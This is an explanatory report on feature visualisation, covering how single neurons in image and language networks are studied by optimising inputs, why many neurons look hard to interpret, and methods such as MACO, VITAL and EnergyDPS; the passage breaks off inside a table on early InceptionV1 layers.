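# Feature visualisation of single neurons, and why most neurons are hard to match to human concepts

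## What a neuron is and what it would mean to understand one

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "tabby cat", through many small calculations. A neuron is the unit that does one of these calculations, and it outputs one number for each input. Feature visualisation is a method for studying a single neuron by adjusting an image, step by step, until the neuron's output is high. Researchers hope the final image will show what the neuron responds to.

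People need methods such as feature visualisation because nobody writes a network's rules by hand. Training automatically adjusts millions of numbers until the network produces the right outputs on a large collection of examples, and it leaves no record of what any neuron is for. For some neurons, feature visualisation produces an image that is easy to read, such as a curve or a dog's head. For many, it produces a jumble of apparently unrelated parts or a texture that has no name. The usual conclusion is that most neurons mix unrelated concepts. That view has been openly disputed since October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued that poor tools and too little imagination account for most of the apparent opacity, as reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

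### Single cells in the brain

The idea of explaining a visual system one cell at a time comes from neuroscience. In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded from several hundred cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while shining spots and slits of light into their eyes. They based their findings on 45 of the cells, each observed for two to nine hours. One cell fired strongly at a narrow vertical slit of light but did not respond when the slit was turned horizontal. They explained that light on a central strip of the cell's field excited it, while light on the flanks inhibited it. The whole length of a vertical slit therefore excited the cell, while most of a horizontal slit fell on the flanks.

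If some cells respond to edges and later ones to more complicated shapes, the series might end in a cell for one particular person. Jerome Lettvin joked about this in a 1969 lecture at MIT, in a story about a surgeon who cuts out a patient's memory of his mother and then moves on to "grandmother cells". Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, recounts the story and notes that the Polish physiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed a similar idea at about the same time. Hubel doubted that such a cell existed but had no good alternative. The rival idea is that a face corresponds to a pattern of activity across many cells, each of which takes part in many patterns. Recordings from epilepsy patients later gave some support to both ideas. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, review cells that fire for different photographs of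 Jennifer Aniston and also for her written and spoken name. But they also show a cell that fired for the actors Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren and not for Sylvester Stallone, though all three appeared in *Rocky* films. They attribute this to an association the patient had learned, while other researchers think that some cells of this kind respond to visual likeness. Researchers now also disagree about whether and how two things that excite the same artificial neuron are related.

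### What an artificial neuron computes

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed number, called a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common such function in image networks is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 that receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6:

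0.34 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 0.4 + 1.01 × 0.6 = 0.666

The sum is positive, so the neuron outputs 0.666. This output is its activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is well above zero. A second neuron in the same example has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum on the same inputs is about −3.02, so its activation is 0. Positive weights play the part of excitation in Hubel and Wiesel's cats, and negative weights the part of inhibition. (Real networks usually add a constant to the sum as well, which shifts the point at which the neuron starts to fire.)

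A layer is a set of neurons that all take the same inputs. The first layer of an image network takes as input the brightness and colour values of the pixels, the second takes the activations of the first, and so on up to a last layer that gives one score for each possible label. Without the ReLU or another nonlinear function between them, a stack of layers could compute nothing more than a single layer of weighted sums can.

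Most research on feature visualisation concerns convolutional networks such as InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google also known as GoogLeNet. In these networks a neuron's weights form a small grid called a filter, which might be five by five. The network applies the same filter at every position of the image, so it treats a curve the same way wherever the curve appears. The outputs form a map of where the filter's pattern occurs, and the filter and its map together are called a channel. A filter applied at 28 by 28 positions produces a map of 784 numbers. Feucht and Bau point out that researchers disagree about what "neuron" refers to. Some reserve the word for one position in the map, while in most work on feature visualisation it means the whole channel.

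A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through its layers. Each neuron produces one activation per token, which depends on both the token and the text before it. Feucht and Bau describe a neuron, found by Wes Gurnee and his coauthors, that is active when the text is Python code. Two differences from image networks matter for the rest of this report. Tokens, unlike pixels, cannot change by tiny amounts, which makes it harder to build an ideal input step by step. In many recent language models, an activation can also be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so researchers describe the two signs, or poles, of a neuron separately.

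### Directions

Since each neuron takes a weighted sum of the layer before it, information can sit in a combination of neurons as easily as in one. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, A and B, with these invented activations:

| Photograph | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Car | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neuron A responds equally to a cat and a car, and neuron B responds equally to a cat and a dog, but the difference A − B picks out the cat perfectly. If we plot A on the horizontal axis and B on the vertical, each photograph is a point, and A − B is a direction along which we can measure each point's position. A direction is any weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, so A itself is the direction with weights 1 and 0. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, each adding a dimension, but the arithmetic is the same.

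A neuron in the next layer with weights 1 and −1 would compute A − B and would be a clean cat detector, even though neither of its inputs is one. So a network need not give each concept its own neuron. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit this point to a 1986 work by Smolensky. Single neurons are still a reasonable place to start because the ReLU acts on each one separately, which makes them more than an arbitrary choice of axes.

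### Three claims in "this neuron detects cats"

In this field, a concept is a property of the input that people can recognise and describe, whether or not it has a one-word name. Saying that a neuron detects the concept "cat" can mean that it is sensitive (it fires when a cat is present), that it is selective (it fires for nothing else), or that the network uses it, so that its firing counts as evidence of a cat in later layers and raises the final score for "cat".

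These come apart easily. Take 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show a cat, and four invented neurons that can affect the "cat" score only through the weight in the last column:

| Neuron | Fires on cat photos (of 100) | Fires on other photos (of 900) | Weight in the "cat" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 5 | 2 |
| Q | 95 | 90 | 2 |
| R | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| S | 95 | 5 | 0 |

P is as good a cat detector as anyone could reasonably ask for. Q is just as sensitive, but it also fires on one in ten of the other photographs, so only 95 of its 185 firings are for cats. R never fires without a cat, but it misses 88 of them, perhaps because it responds only to Siamese cats. Someone who looked at R's top-activating examples, the images in the collection that activate it most, would see cats in every one and might label it "cat". S has the same record as P, but an activation of 5 adds 10 to the "cat" score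 through P and nothing through S, so one could study S and learn nothing about how this network recognises cats.

The network can also use a neuron that is not selective. Neuron A in the two-neuron example fires equally for cats and cars, but a later neuron that computes A − B still uses it to detect cats, because subtracting B cancels A's response to cars.

Real activations are graded, which makes the first two claims even less clear-cut. A neuron that outputs 9 for cats and 2 for cars is selective if "firing" means anything above 5, but not if it means anything above 1. Selectivity is also the hardest of the three to establish, because no one can test a neuron on every possible input. Brain recordings have the same limit. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 human cells that responded to exactly one picture, 86 of which also responded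 to the matching written name, but these cells might have responded to other pictures that weren't shown.

Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several that seem unrelated. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is channel 55 of InceptionV1's layer 4e. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A monosemantic neuron can also respond to varied images. Another InceptionV1 neuron fires for dog heads facing either left or right, and Olah and colleagues count these as one concept, although the arrangements of pixels are quite different. A person therefore has to judge whether the things a neuron responds to are unrelated. Both terms describe only what activates a neuron, so a monosemantic neuron could, like S, have no effect on the network's output.

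Olah and colleagues tried to support all three claims for a family of InceptionV1 neurons that they believe detect curves. Feature visualisation produced curves, and the photographs that excited the neurons most contained curves at the expected angle. Artificial drawings of curves also excited them, while straight lines and sharp corners did so only weakly. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle started. These results are evidence about sensitivity and selectivity. The researchers also traced through the weights how the neuron assembles a curve from shorter curves and lines, and they set weights by hand that reproduced much of its behaviour. Their only argument about use is that the later neurons that draw on the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other things that contain curves. They still allowed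 that some rare second kind of image might also excite the neurons.

### Why a neuron can look opaque

A neuron's images may make no sense for at least four reasons, and evidence for one does little to show whether the others also apply.

A neuron may really mix unrelated concepts. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. To show that a neuron mixes concepts, one needs to find the whole range of inputs that excite it and rule out a property they share. Olah and colleagues thought they had ruled one out for the cat and car neuron, because its feature visualisations contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Cammarata, one of those colleagues, now describes the same unit as a V-shape neuron, in a passage thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*. A plain V that belongs to neither an animal nor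 a car could help test the two readings, because it should excite the neuron only if the neuron detects V shapes.

A neuron may also respond to a single pattern that has no common name. Early layers of InceptionV1 contain neurons that fire when one side of a patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. These neurons, which Olah and colleagues call high-low frequency detectors, puzzled them at first, but they later concluded that the neurons help to find the edges of objects against a blurred background. Language models contain odder examples. Cammarata describes one neuron that is active on text where a bargain purchase has turned out better than the expensive alternative and somebody feels vindicated. A long description of such a neuron is acceptable if it predicts the neuron's activation on inputs that were not used to write it.

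A neuron may also carry only part of a pattern that is spread over many neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Anyone who studied neuron 1 alone would be puzzled to find that it fires for both cats and chairs. Something similar seems to happen in InceptionV1, where Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector in one layer and then, in the next, a car signal spread over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. They called this superposition. It can't be found by studying one neuron, only by finding a direction (a combination of neurons) that is clearer than the individual neurons.

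Sometimes a neuron seems to match no single concept because it has been described badly. Cammarata reports a language-model neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on web-address gibberish and some Bengali, which made it look like an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the gibberish and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there as well. The researcher may also be looking for the wrong concepts. According to Feucht and Bau, Gurnee and his coauthors suggest that a small model may have one feature for text in capitals, where a large one has separate neurons for acronyms, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. A search of the large model for a "capitals" neuron would find several poor matches, even though each detects something narrower well.

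## How an image is made for a single neuron

Feature visualisation turns the question of what a neuron responds to into a search. The weights of the network stay fixed, and a program changes the image. If a(x) is the neuron's activation for an image x, the aim is to find

x* = arg max a(x)

which means the image x* with the highest activation of all. Dumitru Erhan and his coauthors introduced this idea, also called activation maximisation, in 2009. Trying every image is hopeless, since even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. But for any given image, a program can calculate the gradient, a list that gives, for each pixel value, how fast the activation would rise if that value went up slightly. It can then repeat a simple update, which Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write as

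x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

The fraction is the gradient, and η is the learning rate, a number that sets how far each step goes. Training a network relies on the same kind of calculation, except that it changes the weights and leaves the images alone. The whole loop runs as follows:

1. The program fills an image with random noise.
2. It runs the image through the network as far as the chosen neuron and records the activation.
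3. It works backwards through the same layers to calculate the gradient for every pixel value.
4. It moves every pixel value a little in the direction that raises the activation, and keeps the values within the range that a screen can display.
5. It goes back to step 2, and stops after a fixed number of rounds.

Zhu and Cangelosi used 1,000 rounds per image. The loop usually ends near a local maximum, where any small change would lower the activation, although a completely different image might activate the neuron more.

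Searching a collection of photographs for the ones that activate the neuron most is easier than optimising an image, but it can't isolate what the neuron responds to. If a neuron detects beaks, its top photographs will also show feathers, branches and sky, and you can't tell from the photographs alone which of these mattered. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argue that optimisation separates what causes the activation from what merely tends to accompany the cause, because it only draws things that raise the activation.

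### Two small examples

For example, a neuron with a 3 by 3 filter might respond to a vertical edge, dark on the left and bright on the right. Pixel values run from −1 (black) through 0 (grey) to 1 (white), and the activation is the weighted sum of the pixels, without a ReLU. With a ReLU, a starting image with a negative sum would have a gradient of zero and would never change. The gradient of a weighted sum is the list of weights, so with η = 0.1, each step adds a tenth of the filter to the image. Pixels that reach −1 or 1 stay there.

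| Row of the patch | Filter weights | Random start | After 1 step | After 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −1, 0, 1 | 0.1, −0.2, 0.0 | 0.0, −0.2, 0.1 | −1, −0.2, 1 |
| Middle | −2, 0, 2 | −0.1, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | −1, 0.3, 1 |
| Bottom | −1, 0, 1 | 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.0 | −1, 0.1, 1 |
| Activation | | 0 | 1.2 | 8 |

The finished patch shows the signs of the filter's weights but not their sizes, with black pixels where the weights are negative and white pixels where they are positive. The weights in the middle row are twice as large as those in the other two rows, but the limit on pixel values gives all three rows the same contrast. If we limited the sum of the squared pixel values instead, the best patch would be a scaled copy of the filter, with the strongest contrast in the middle row. So even here, the picture depends partly on which limit we choose, and not only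 on the neuron. The weights in the middle column are zero, so its three pixels keep their random starting values, and someone who saw only the finished patch couldn't tell that they are irrelevant.

Now suppose a unit computes two scores and outputs the larger one. One score comes from the same filter, and the other comes from that filter turned by 90 degrees, which responds to a horizontal edge, dark above and bright below. The random start in the table scores 0 for the vertical edge and 0.6 for the horizontal one. Only the larger score affects the output, so the gradient is the horizontal filter and the loop draws a horizontal edge. Changing only the right-hand pixel in the middle row of the start, from 0.1 to 0.5, raises the vertical score to 0.8, and the loop draws a vertical edge instead. Both images are correct, but each shows only one of the two patterns the unit responds to.

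If the unit added the two scores instead, its best patch would be a diagonal edge, dark at the upper left and bright at the lower right, even though neither filter is diagonal. So when a neuron seems to mix two concepts, an image that blends them doesn't show whether the neuron needs both together or would respond to either alone.

### Why the plain method gives noise

On a real network, the loop as described produces an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns, yet the neuron responds strongly to it. Adjusting the learning rate doesn't solve the problem, according to *Feature Visualization*. After enough steps, some of what the neuron really detects also tends to appear, but the fine patterns dominate.

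Researchers call such patterns high-frequency. Any image is a sum of waves of brightness. Some rise and fall slowly across the whole picture, like the shading of a sky, and others alternate every pixel or two. The slow waves have low frequencies and carry most of the energy in photographs. The plain loop makes the high-frequency waves far too strong.

The noise comes partly from the way the gradient travels back to the pixels. Many networks shrink their maps from layer to layer, either by applying a filter only at every second position or by merging neighbouring values. On the way back, some pixels receive larger contributions than their neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert think this is an important part of the explanation, but they do not claim to understand the noise fully. Zhu and Cangelosi connect the noise with adversarial examples,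 which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference but the network labels them differently. In an image with 150,528 values, many changes too small to see can add up to a large change in activation.

### Four remedies

The oldest remedy is a penalty on unnatural images. The program then searches for

x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)]

where R(x), the regulariser, is large for images that look wrong, and λ sets how much that counts. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has only 1. Blurring the image a little after every step has a similar effect. Both also work against real detail: the row 0, 0, 1, 1 contains a perfectly good edge and still incurs a penalty. A filter that smooths within regions but preserves edges is slightly better.

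Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that the program finds an image that activates the neuron strongly on average across all these versions. If a one-pixel checkerboard shifts by one pixel, every dark square lands on a light one and the next step tends to undo what the last one drew, whereas a curve is still a curve after the same shift. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps. At each step, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

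A third approach uses a learned prior, a model of what photographs look like. Usually this is a generator, a second network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. The program adjusts the list instead of the pixels, so it can only produce images the generator can make. This approach gives the most photorealistic results.

The most important remedy in *Feature Visualization* was to change the coordinates in which the loop works. The program stores the image as a set of waves (its Fourier transform), multiplies each wave by a fixed factor that is large for slow waves and small for fast ones, and adds the waves up to get the pixels. Suppose a slow wave has the factor 10, a fast wave has the factor 1, and the activation is equally sensitive to both. The program multiplies by the factor twice, once when it computes the gradient and once when it rebuilds the image, so each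 plain gradient step changes the slow wave in the image 100 times as much as the fast one. Unlike a penalty, this method still lets fast waves grow if the gradient keeps pointing in their direction.

Colours need similar treatment. In photographs, the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured these correlations in the training images and had the program adjust mixtures of the three colours that vary independently. The images improved and formed faster. They could not tell whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also lead it to different images. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving when they ran it for vastly more steps, which suggests that the coordinates only add speed. But even without any of the other remedies, the new coordinates still seemed to reduce the fine patterns.

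### What a stronger prior hides

Each of these remedies adds an assumption about what images should look like. *Feature Visualization* places the methods on a scale from unconstrained optimisation to real photographs. Near the unconstrained end, an image contains little that doesn't affect the neuron, but it may look unlike anything the network processes in use. Images near the photographic end are easy to recognise but also easy to misread. For example, a generator trained on photographs can hardly draw a dog's eyes without its head. If a neuron detected only dogs' eyes, the generated image would show a whole dog, and a reader would reasonably conclude that the neuron detects dogs.

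*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) states the problem in terms of probability. The image that maximises a(x) − λR(x) is the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x)) × exp(−λR(x)). The second factor doesn't depend on the neuron and acts as a hidden prior, so an image made with a smoothness penalty reflects both the neuron and the researcher's preference for smooth images.

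When several images are made for the same target, the one with the highest activation is not always the most recognisable. Bladon and Bent (2026) found this in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*. TRIBE v2 is a model from Meta that predicts how a person's brain scan will respond to video, at about 20,000 points on the cortex. Bladon and Bent maximised the predicted response of whole brain regions, which are much larger targets than a single neuron, but they used the same kind of loop, with waves as coordinates and no learned prior. One target was the fusiform face area, which responds to faces. All five random starts led to images with facial features. The image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, and the cleanest face they obtained, with a distinct eye, nose and mouth, did not have the highest activation.

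Bladon and Bent also compared an optimised image with real ones. Their main image produced a predicted response of 0.339 in the face area, against 0.080 for a photograph of a face and 0.039 for a drawing. A colour version scored slightly higher, at 0.343, but it had a fine pink and green texture over the face, and they think some of the activation came from that texture. They used only one photograph and one drawing, and they judged the clarity of the faces themselves, so the exact ratio means little. They advise choosing an image by eye from several runs, but someone who expects a face will tend to choose the image that looks most like one.

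### One position or a whole channel

In a convolutional network, the loop can maximise either one position in a map or the whole channel. If the target is one position, the pattern appears only in the part of the image that feeds that position. If it is the channel, the program maximises the average activation over the whole map. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* show channels, which is why so many feature visualisations repeat a pattern like wallpaper. In a map of 28 by 28 positions, a single curve with an activation of 9 adds only 9/784, about 0.011, to the average. Drawing more curves raises the average much faster than perfecting the first. The repetition is therefore not evidence of whether the neuron responds more strongly to many copies than to one.

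Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. Zhu and Cangelosi treat one position in that list as the counterpart of a channel and combine its values across all patches.

For a neuron in the last layer, which stands for a label such as "bell pepper", the program can maximise either the label's raw score, called a logit, or its probability. The network computes the logits first and then converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. With only two labels, each with a logit of 2, both have a probability of 0.5. If the second label's logit falls to −2, the probability of the first rises to 0.98, although the evidence for it has not changed. A program that maximises the probability can therefore succeed by removing signs of other things from the image. Maximising the logit avoids this, and in the experience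 of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert it also gives better images.

### Neurons that respond to several patterns

The two-pattern unit above showed how a single image can hide part of what a neuron responds to. One solution is to optimise several images at the same time and reward them for differing from one another. *Feature Visualization* measures the difference with a technique from artistic style transfer. For each image, the program calculates a table G, the Gram matrix, in which every entry compares two channels i and j of a layer:

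G(i, j) = Σ Aᵢ(p) · Aⱼ(p), summed over all positions p

Here Aᵢ(p) is the activation of channel i at position p. The entry is large if the two channels are active in the same places. Since the sum runs over all positions, the table records which patterns occur together but not where, which makes it a description of texture more than of layout. The program then writes each table out as one long list of numbers and adds this term to the objective:

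diversity = − Σ (Gₘ · Gₙ) / (‖Gₘ‖ ‖Gₙ‖), summed over all pairs of different images m and n

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional. For example, with two images and a layer of two channels, the similarity is 0 if one image activates only the first channel and the other activates only the second, so the diversity term is also 0. If both images activate only the first channel, the similarity is 1, and the term falls to −2 because the sum counts the pair in both orders.

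For one InceptionV1 channel, the ordinary method produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and edges that curved downwards. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards. All of them showed fur, which suggested that the channel responds to fur. The top-activating photographs were broadly consistent with this reading, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. The diversity term can also sometimes add unrelated things, such as stray eyes, because it pushes the images to differ.

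Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, had earlier used the starting point to choose among patterns. They worked on a version of AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 labels, and their method for a label neuron has these steps:

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs with that label.
2. Run each one through the network and record the 4,096 activations of a late layer.
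3. Reduce each list of 4,096 numbers to 50 and then to 2, so that every photograph becomes a point on a flat map, with similar photographs close together.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters.
5. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel, which gives a blurry picture.
6. Run the usual loop ten times, each time from one of these blurry pictures instead of from noise.

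For the "grocery store" neuron, the results included rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. For "bell pepper", they included single red peppers, groups of them, and green peppers on the plant. For neurons in the middle of the network, which have no label, the method started from the 1,000 images, out of a set of 50,000, that activated the neuron most.

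The starting picture strongly influences the result. The network's top labels for two of the "grocery store" images were "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the method reproduces the real variety within a class, since many of the training photographs for that label do show rows of fruit. But it also means that the photographs determined much of what the images show. Nor does the number of patterns measure how many kinds of thing the neuron responds to, because a procedure that divides photographs into ten clusters will find ten regardless.

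The same paper describes a way to reduce repeated fragments, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. The program first makes a blurry object in the middle of the image and then sharpens it, taking more steps for pixels near the centre than for those at the edge. This makes a single central object more likely but does not guarantee one.

### Methods for larger networks

The 2017 recipe worked on InceptionV1 but fails on many later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) looked for the reason by making ten images for each of 1,000 labels in a vision transformer and averaging the strength of the waves in them. The images had much more energy in the high-frequency waves than photographs do. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG. They suggest that in very deep networks, the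 extra weight on low-frequency waves no longer suppresses the high-frequency ones.

Their method, MACO, fixes the strengths outright. A wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks lie. MACO sets every magnitude to the average for a large set of photographs and lets the program change only the phases:

φ* = arg max E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))))]

In this formula, r is the fixed magnitudes, φ is the phases, F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, τ is a random change to the image, and E is the average over such changes. MACO adjusts only the phases because experiments show that people recognise objects mainly by phase. It has half as many numbers to adjust as the older method and needs only two kinds of random change, cropping and added noise, while the older method needed about a dozen on VGG.

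To compare the methods, Fel and colleagues made images for 500 labels and showed them to six other classifiers. For images from one ResNet, a common type of deep convolutional network, those classifiers chose the intended label 82 to 97 per cent of the time with MACO and 20 to 64 per cent with the older recipe. This shows that MACO images look more like the things the labels name, but not that they more accurately represent what the ResNet responds to. The test also covered only label neurons, not neurons in the intermediate layers.

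Making the images more realistic also lowers the activation they produce. Removing MACO's refinements one after another, until neither cropping nor added noise was left, raised the average logit from 5.1 to 11.7 but moved the images further from real photographs. The MACO paper acknowledges that some true properties of a network may only be visible in images that don't resemble photographs. For example, MACO cannot produce an image made entirely of fine stripes, even for a neuron that detects them, because such an image has nearly all its energy in a few fast waves.

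MACO works better for some kinds of neuron than for others. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) took photographs that a network had labelled, picked the six neurons that contributed most to each label, and made one MACO image for all six together. A ResNet gave this image the same label as the photograph in 92 per cent of cases, but a vision transformer did so in only 11 per cent. When they replaced the transformer's neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set, the figure rose to 99 per cent. MACO can therefore make usable images for that transformer, which suggests that the original neurons were poor targets.

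*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the distribution of an image's activations to that of reference images, instead of maximising the neuron's activation. For a neuron inside the network, the references are the patches of photographs that activate it most. The method records how strongly the channels of several earlier layers respond to these patches, then changes an image until the distributions in those layers are similar. It compares two distributions by sorting their values and pairing them by rank. If a channel has the values 5, 1 and 3 on the new image and 2, 6 and 4 on the reference, the method pairs 5 with 6, 3 with 4 and 1 with 2. Each pair differs by 1, so the loss, the average squared difference, is 1. The loss doesn't depend on where in the image the values occur. An image tiled with dog heads would produce far more high values than a photograph of one dog, so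 the loss discourages repetition.

Matching everything in the reference images would also copy irrelevant backgrounds, such as the grass behind an animal. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the target neuron. An image for a neuron inside the network takes two to three minutes to make, including the reference calculations.

MACO and VITAL also hide the leftover noise seen in the middle column of the 3 by 3 example. They add up the gradients that each part of the image receives over the whole run, and make a part transparent if it received very little.

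VITAL's images are easier to recognise, but they are closer to a composite of the top-activating examples than to an image of what excites the neuron most, so anything misleading in those examples carries over. Because the method averages the sorted values over all reference images, a neuron that responds to both cats and cars would presumably yield a blend of the two.

The method that Zhou and colleagues propose, EnergyDPS, gives up the idea of a single best image. They point out that the most extreme member of a distribution can be very unlike a typical one. They start from the distribution of natural images, p(x), and make each image more or less likely according to its activation s(x):

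q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

They prove that, of all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A larger β gives the activation more influence. With three kinds of image and β = 1, the effect looks like this:

| Kind of image | Share of natural images | Activation | Share under q |
|---|---|---|---|
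| Common | 90% | 0 | 42.6% |
| Uncommon | 9% | 2 | 31.5% |
| Rare | 1% | 4 | 25.9% |

Activation maximisation would show only the rare kind, whereas samples from q also include the uncommon kind, which activates the neuron moderately. Nobody can write down p(x), so EnergyDPS uses a diffusion model in its place. The model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps, and at each step EnergyDPS also steers the image towards higher activation.

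Zhou and colleagues tested this on 100 features from a variant of the sparse autoencoder in DINOv3, an image network. They adjusted the methods to reach similar activations, and four people rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four images shared a meaning. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92. But a diffusion model is a strong learned prior, so the problem with the dog's eyes applies here too. The clarity ratings don't show whether the clear content came from the feature or from the diffusion model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may favour natural-looking explanations and miss evidence that looks unnatural but matters to the network.

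### Why text is harder

All of these methods change the input by tiny amounts, which is impossible with words. Testing every possible input works only for the shortest ones. BERT, a language model from 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,522 words and pieces of words, so there are 30,522 possible inputs of length one, about 932 million of length two and about 28 trillion of length three.

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues avoided this problem by allowing inputs that weren't words. BERT receives a word as a list of 30,522 numbers, with a 1 for that word and 0 everywhere else. They let all these numbers take any value, so the input could be a blend of thousands of words. They then ran gradient ascent for 5,000 steps on each of 924 neurons. They also tried every item in the vocabulary to find the one that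 activated each neuron most.

The average activation was 42.5 for the blends and 1.3 for the best real words. But the blends didn't resemble words. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.124. In the same space, "sofa" scores 0.67 with "couch" and 0.15 with "unit". For 99.7 per cent of the neurons, the word nearest to the blend was not the word that activated the neuron most.

The method worked better with groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, the researchers picked the neurons that the word activated most strongly, relative to the highest activation any word produced in them, and optimised an input for the whole group. The intended word was never the nearest one to the result with groups of 10 neurons, but it was the nearest in 67 per cent of cases with groups of 250. The researchers admit that this test is somewhat circular, because the word itself determined the group.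 It still shows that gradient ascent can recover a word from BERT when the input is optimised for enough of the neurons that the word strongly activates.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT do not stand for words. Their results with groups of neurons fit that conclusion, but their results with single neurons are weak evidence for it. They used no regulariser for single neurons, and without one, an image network produces noise even for neurons that clearly detect curves. The high-scoring blends may be the text equivalent of that noise, as they recognise. Each input also had only one word that could change, so the experiment could not detect neurons that respond to a phrase or a topic.

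Earlier attempts kept the input close to real words during the search, which makes the results readable but rules out any optimum that lies between words. Baeumel and colleagues object that the best real word reaches only about 3 per cent of the activation a neuron can produce. But BERT receives only real words in normal use, so the other 97 per cent may have little to do with what the neuron does in practice. In Baeumel and colleagues' first experiments, a regulariser that pulls blended inputs towards real words made the results more word-like.

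## What the images show from early layers to late ones

InceptionV1 is still the easiest network for following feature visualisation from early layers to late ones, because the online appendix to *Feature Visualization* has an image for every channel from layer 3a to layer 5b. Researchers call these layers mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a and so on, and identify a channel by its layer and number, as in "mixed4e unit 55". Three simpler layers come before mixed3a, and the first, conv2d0, takes the pixels as input.

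### Edges, colours and textures

About 85 per cent of the filters in conv2d0, the first layer of InceptionV1, detect either lines or contrasting colours, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, which summarises a survey of the early layers by Olah, Cammarata and their coauthors. The first layers of other image networks are much the same. The line detectors are roughly Gabor filters, a few parallel stripes of positive and negative weights that fade out towards the sides. InceptionV1's are rather messy, perhaps because the training methods of the time did not adjust the earliest layers well.

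These first-layer filters take pixels as input, so a picture of their weights shows what excites them, and feature visualisation isn't needed. An edge detector can be described well by the angle of the edge, its width and which side is dark. But this description doesn't match any everyday concept, because a vertical edge with its dark side on the left could belong to a door, a tree trunk, a letter or a shadow on a wall, and people have never needed a word for what those patches have in common.

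What the edge means for the network depends on the weights in later layers. Suppose an edge detector E fires for "dark on the left, bright on the right", M fires for the mirror image, and H fires for horizontal edges. On a photograph of a white post against a dark hedge, E outputs 2 all along the left side of the post, M outputs 2 all along the right side, and H outputs 0. Three invented neurons in the next layer use E differently:

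| Later neuron | What it adds up | Sum for the post | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | E at three heights | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | A long vertical boundary |
| Y | E on the left, M on the right | 2 + 2 = 4 | A bright vertical stripe |
| Z | H minus E | 0 − 2 = −2, so it outputs 0 | A horizontal edge with no vertical edge |

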